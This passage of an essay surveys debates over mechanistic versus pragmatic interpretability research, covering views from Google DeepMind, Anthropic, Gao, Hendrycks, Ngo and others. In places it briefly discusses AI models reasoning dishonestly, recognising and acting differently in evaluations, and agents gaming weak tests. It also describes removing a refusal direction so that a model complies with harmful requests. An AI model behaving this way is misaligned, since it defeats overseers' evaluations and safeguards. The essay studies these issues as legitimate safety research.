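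In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Amodei described interpretability as one of several independent defences, along with training a model to have good values, monitoring it in use, and passing laws. He thought interpretability had a unique advantage because it could in principle show what a model would do in a situation that nobody can test. He compared this to opening a watch that still keeps time and finding a part that will soon break. A watchmaker can do this because watchmakers know what every part is for, but researchers do not yet have that knowledge of networks. Still, a watchmaker who finds a worn gear can tell that the watch needs repair without examining the rest of it.

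Anthropic's practice has also moved towards narrower aims. On its web page in late November 2026, the interpretability team wrote that its early work had focused on mapping models' internal mechanisms, and that it now increasingly applies its methods to real models to detect unsafe behaviour and dishonest reasoning. The team still wants to explain how models behave, but its description of its current work would fit Google DeepMind's approach quite well.

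### Kästner and Crook on understanding the whole system

The philosophers Lena Kästner and Barnaby Crook, in *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that safety depends on knowing how a system works as a whole. They criticise what they call a divide-and-conquer strategy, in which researchers develop a separate explanation method for each kind of user and decision. One method may show a refused loan applicant which change would have led to approval, while another lists the factors that most affected the decision. Kästner and Crook think that people cannot predict how the system will behave in a new setting from any number of these explanations. They think researchers must find out what the system's parts do and how they work together, as biologists do with organisms.

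Their main example is CLIP, a model that matches images with text. Researchers found that CLIP classified an apple as a phone when they stuck a paper label reading "phone" on it. It made this mistake because some of its neurons respond both to a thing and to its written name. Highlighting the label as the important part of the image would not explain why CLIP relied on it. A similar weakness in an airport weapons scanner could be disastrous, and nobody can test every possible image.

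The example supports looking inside models, but it does not show that the account must be complete. The researchers explained the mistake without knowing what most of CLIP was doing. Anyone who has thought of the problem can also test for it easily with pen and paper. The explanation was valuable because it suggested which other mistakes to expect. However, researchers who study only known problems would be less likely to find such neurons, so the case does favour broad exploration.

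Kästner and Crook do not ask for strict completeness either. In reply to the objection that large models are too complex, they write that researchers need not explain every weight and that fairly abstract descriptions will often be enough. They add that the same patterns recur within a network. For example, a circuit of about 50,000 weights in the InceptionV1 image network detects curves. Researchers described its algorithm in a few sentences and then built a version by hand that responded to images very similarly.

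Critics also object that companies develop models faster than anyone can study them. Kästner and Crook reply that findings about one model may transfer to others. They add that slowness could be an advantage, because requiring some mechanistic explanation before a company uses a system in high-stakes settings would give politicians and the public time to respond. That is a reason to delay a risky system, but it does not show that the explanation would make the system safe. Kästner and Crook accept that the effort may be worthwhile only when the stakes are high, and they consider simpler explanation methods a useful complement.

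### Slow progress, short timelines and self-deception

Nanda's team at Google DeepMind once shared the ambitious goal. The researchers say they gave it up partly because progress, including their own, had disappointed them. Sparse autoencoders still left large errors, self-repair still made experiments hard to interpret, and models designed to be readable showed no sign of becoming cheap enough for leading companies to use. The goal had also become harder to reach. A modern model may reason at length, use software tools and respond to the results over many steps, so an explanation of a single next word covers only a small part of its behaviour.

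The team suspects that networks have some clear structure, which drives the main features of their behaviour, and a long tail of messy rules of thumb that also affect performance. It thinks interpretability's successes so far have come from the clear structure, and that researchers have made little progress on the rules of thumb. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda for the *80,000 Hours* podcast, reports that Nanda considers the most ambitious vision of the field "probably dead".

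Timing is another reason. In December 2025 the team thought AGI might plausibly arrive within two to five years, and it wanted its research to be useful by then. It thinks the shorter timelines matter most because its work can most easily influence them. But the team would favour frequent feedback even if AGI were 20 years away, because it believes long-term progress usually consists of shorter steps that people can check.

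In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda said that researchers can very easily fool themselves, and that improving the scores of sparse autoencoders had taught him little. He sees proxy tasks as a way to check that a finding is both true and useful.

Gao agrees that a field needs good feedback but thinks ambitious research already has it. Researchers can replace a feature's activations with ones simulated from its explanation, or apply causal scrubbing to a circuit, and measure how much performance the model loses. Current methods still score far below the maximum on these measures. Gao also sees clear progress since 2022, because the circuits in OpenAI's sparse models are far simpler than the GPT-2 circuit for choosing between two names. Gao thinks researchers could eventually build an interpretable counterpart of GPT-1 and use what they learn to build an interpretable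 GPT-2.

Gao acknowledges that these strict tests create an incentive problem. A researcher who spends a year making an old result more rigorous may produce a paper that looks no more impressive than the original. Gao proposes that the field value rigour more. Google DeepMind's team would instead judge ambitious research by what it achieves on practical tasks.

A faithfulness test can show that an account is right but not that anyone can use it, while success on a task can show that a method works without showing why. The team's experience with autoencoders is good evidence against relying on loss recovered, a weak measure of faithfulness, but it counts less against the stricter tests that Gao proposes.

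### Hendrycks and Hiscott on complex systems

Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, and Laura Hiscott object to the whole bottom-up approach in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025). They point out that meteorologists do not forecast the weather by tracking molecules, and that few psychologists explain a decision neuron by neuron. In such complex systems, a huge number of weak interactions produce patterns that are easier to study at a higher level. They think neural networks are also systems of this kind.

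They also argue that an advanced model is too large to capture in an explanation that a person can keep in mind. Its weights take up terabytes, while such an explanation might be one paragraph. If a paragraph could capture what the model does, nobody would have needed such a large model. Developers could shorten the explanation by keeping only the main patterns, but they would lose the unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

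Finally, Hendrycks and Hiscott criticise the field's record, concluding that the returns from interpretability have been "roughly nonexistent". One of their examples is the saliency map, an early technique that highlights the parts of an image that supposedly mattered to a classifier. In 2020 researchers found that the highlighting barely changed when they replaced parts of the network with random values. In 2021 other researchers thought they knew what a neuron in the language model BERT responded to, but the pattern vanished when they tried a different set of sentences. In 2023 a team at DeepMind spent months finding a circuit in Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights, but the circuit worked less well when they slightly changed the format of the task.

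Hendrycks and Hiscott would rather study representations, which are patterns of activity across many neurons. Researchers have already used these to make models more honest or to remove dangerous knowledge. Hendrycks and Hiscott suggest that Amodei's own comparison to an MRI favours this approach, since an MRI scan shows which areas of a brain are active but cannot trace a thought from neuron to neuron.

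Networks are so large that a complete account of one is unlikely to be short, but few researchers who seek complete understanding expect a short one. Olah thinks a network may be harder to reverse engineer than the Linux kernel, and ARC would accept an explanation as large as the network if a program could use it. Every short explanation, including those based on representations, can miss unusual cases. If rare cases matter most, that is a reason to want more detail, but also to doubt that anyone can provide it.

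*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) offers a different reply to the argument from complexity. Simon and colleagues agree that networks are complex, but point out that researchers can measure every weight and activation and know the exact rule by which training changes the weights, which is access that few sciences have. They think simple laws are already emerging, for example about how performance improves with scale. They compare the theory they expect with physics, and mechanistic interpretability with biology. But they do not want the theory to describe everything, because a theory as detailed as the thing it describes would be useless. Their reply therefore gives reason to expect general laws of training, which would help people who study mechanisms, but no reason to expect a complete account of any one network.

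In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts disputes the claim that interpretability has had no practical benefits. In 2013, researchers used a new way of examining an image classifier to build a better one. More recently, the discovery of induction heads led to improvements in another family of language models. These examples refute the claim. But most of them made models more capable rather than safer, and none required complete mechanistic understanding, so they do little to support that goal.

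### Whether proxy tasks displace understanding

Some critics think the pragmatic approach will undermine the understanding it relies on. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a 2026 blog post by Yogesh, says progress can be judged by what researchers have learned about a model or by how much they have improved a safety measure. Yogesh expects the second standard to take over because it is easier to apply. Researchers who study a model's internals must also compete with people who simply prompt it, which is faster. The projects that survive would then be those that beat prompting on a task, even if others taught the field more.

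Yogesh's example is the natural language autoencoder, which describes activations in words. It does not count as a mechanistic explanation, because nobody can tell which part of an activation led to which part of the description. Yogesh argues that it may also fail as a safety tool, because it can describe thoughts that the activation does not contain.

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* shows why this is hard to settle. On 26% of problems in a standard coding benchmark, the descriptions indicated that Claude knew it was being evaluated, compared with less than 1% of the real conversations examined. The tool may be detecting evaluation awareness, but benchmark problems also look different from ordinary conversations, and the model that writes the descriptions might infer a test from the topic alone. Only experiments that change the activations could rule out the second explanation.

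In reply to the general charge against proxy tasks, Google DeepMind's team argues that such a task can itself measure understanding. For example, researchers who think they know why a model behaves deceptively can predict the smallest change to a prompt that would stop the deception. In an earlier project, researchers claimed that one direction in the activations controls refusals, and predicted that removing it would make a model comply with harmful requests. The team's method also includes regular checks that a proxy task still tracks the real goal.

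This reply shows that one project can combine the two ways of judging success, but not that a whole field will. If reviewers and managers reward only results on tasks, researchers will have little reason to pursue discoveries that do not yet apply to a task. The team partly accepts this. Its members agree that some researchers should follow their curiosity, but disagree about how many.

### Ngo, Shah and marginal progress

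Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, raised a broader objection in the comments on Google DeepMind's post. He argued that asking researchers to explain their work's impact in advance steers them away from important discoveries. Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world, especially before they had developed them. Ngo also complained that much of AI safety research had become "marginalist" and no longer tried to solve alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend.

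Shah replied that the vast majority of the world's progress comes from marginal work, so anyone who thinks such work can succeed should generally prefer it. Reading a model's written reasoning, for example, might prevent a catastrophe, even if nobody could be sure of this beforehand. Another participant pointed out that curiosity had also driven much of the AI progress that now worries safety researchers.

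Ngo then withdrew the word "marginalist" because it had combined two complaints. One was about work that mainly produces evidence to persuade politicians and company leaders. The other was about engineering, which tries to make models safer without explaining anything fundamental about intelligence. Ngo thought pragmatic interpretability aimed to be engineering but might become work that mainly produces evidence. A method that stops models from acting differently in tests could become part of a way to fix them, or it could end up mainly as a source of evidence for policy debates.

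Ngo puts the chance of catastrophe below 50% and does not think that everyone will die unless researchers understand intelligence from first principles. He objects to engineering because it depends on luck and can do harm, whereas mechanistic interpretability is one of only two areas of AI safety that seem robustly good to him. Shah accepts that any area might make things worse but expects engineering to reduce risk substantially on balance. He also argues that many modest improvements should be able to raise the chances of success, unless success is already almost certain or almost hopeless.

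Shah's argument is convincing for problems that people can find and fix as they go. It is weaker when the first failure would kill everyone or be irreversible, because marginal progress usually depends on learning from mistakes. But Ngo's alternative is also uncertain. Newton and Darwin are famous because their research succeeded, so their examples are little evidence of how often open-ended research succeeds. Ngo wants methods that researchers can know will work before they rely on them, and no current account of a large model provides that assurance.

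### Disagreements about facts

Much of this dispute is about facts that should become clearer with time, such as whether complete accounts are achievable. The positions are closer than the essays' titles suggest, since Gao concedes that full understanding may be impossible and Google DeepMind's team cannot rule out that more time and investment would achieve it. An interpretable GPT-1 or a full explanation of ARC's 432-weight network would be evidence for Gao's view. If researchers were still stuck on such small networks after several more years, the pessimists would have a much stronger case.

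The choice of goal also depends on how much time people think remains before AGI. The commenter who raised the problem of concealment would call a research programme promising if it could produce results after ten years of effort, perhaps with a lot of help from AI. Someone who expects AGI within five years could agree about the programme's prospects and still decide not to join it.

AI help with interpretability research may arrive sooner than expected. Anthropic's researchers report on the company's *Alignment Science Blog* that autonomous AI agents outperformed human researchers on the open problem of training a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. The agents proposed ideas, ran experiments and built on the results. Inexpensive research of this kind would weaken the objection that a large network contains too much for people to study.

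An agent can measure how well a newly trained model performs, but interpretability has no equally good measure of whether an explanation is complete. Agents that optimise a weak test might produce thousands of explanations that pass it but are wrong. Automation therefore makes Gao's stricter tests more important. Automation would also speed up pragmatic research, but it may speed up the development of new models just as much, leaving less time to understand them.

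### Dividing the field's effort

People who agree on all these facts can still disagree about what the next researcher should do. Shallow Review's *Reverse engineering*, part of a survey of AI safety research, estimates that the equivalent of 100 to 200 people work full time on reverse engineering networks. Suppose the ambitious approach has a 10% chance of success with 150 researchers and a 12% chance with 300. The work of the first 150 could be well worth continuing even if the other 150 would achieve more elsewhere.

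Google DeepMind's team calls ambitious reverse engineering "one bet among several". It wants more people to take a pragmatic approach but does not ask everyone else to stop their work. The team believes that too many researchers choose curiosity-driven projects because they enjoy them, though it admits that it is hard to tell whether ambitious research in particular has too many people. Its advice is meant for universities as well as companies. The team benefits from access to the newest models and their training data, but it believes the approach applies broadly without that access.

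In their AI Frontiers article, Hendrycks and Hiscott argue for a larger shift. They would reduce resources for mechanistic interpretability and plan on the assumption that it will fail, but they would let some exploration continue. On the other side, the commenter who worries about concealment calls pragmatic interpretability "great" and objects only to the field abandoning ambitious work entirely. Kästner and Crook want both broad mechanistic research and explanations for particular users.

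Shah likes most of the ambitious projects and wants them to continue, partly because they may give researchers new ways to work with models. But he dislikes justifying them by the benefits of something that is probably impossible. He told Gao that the two of them might not disagree much about what to do.
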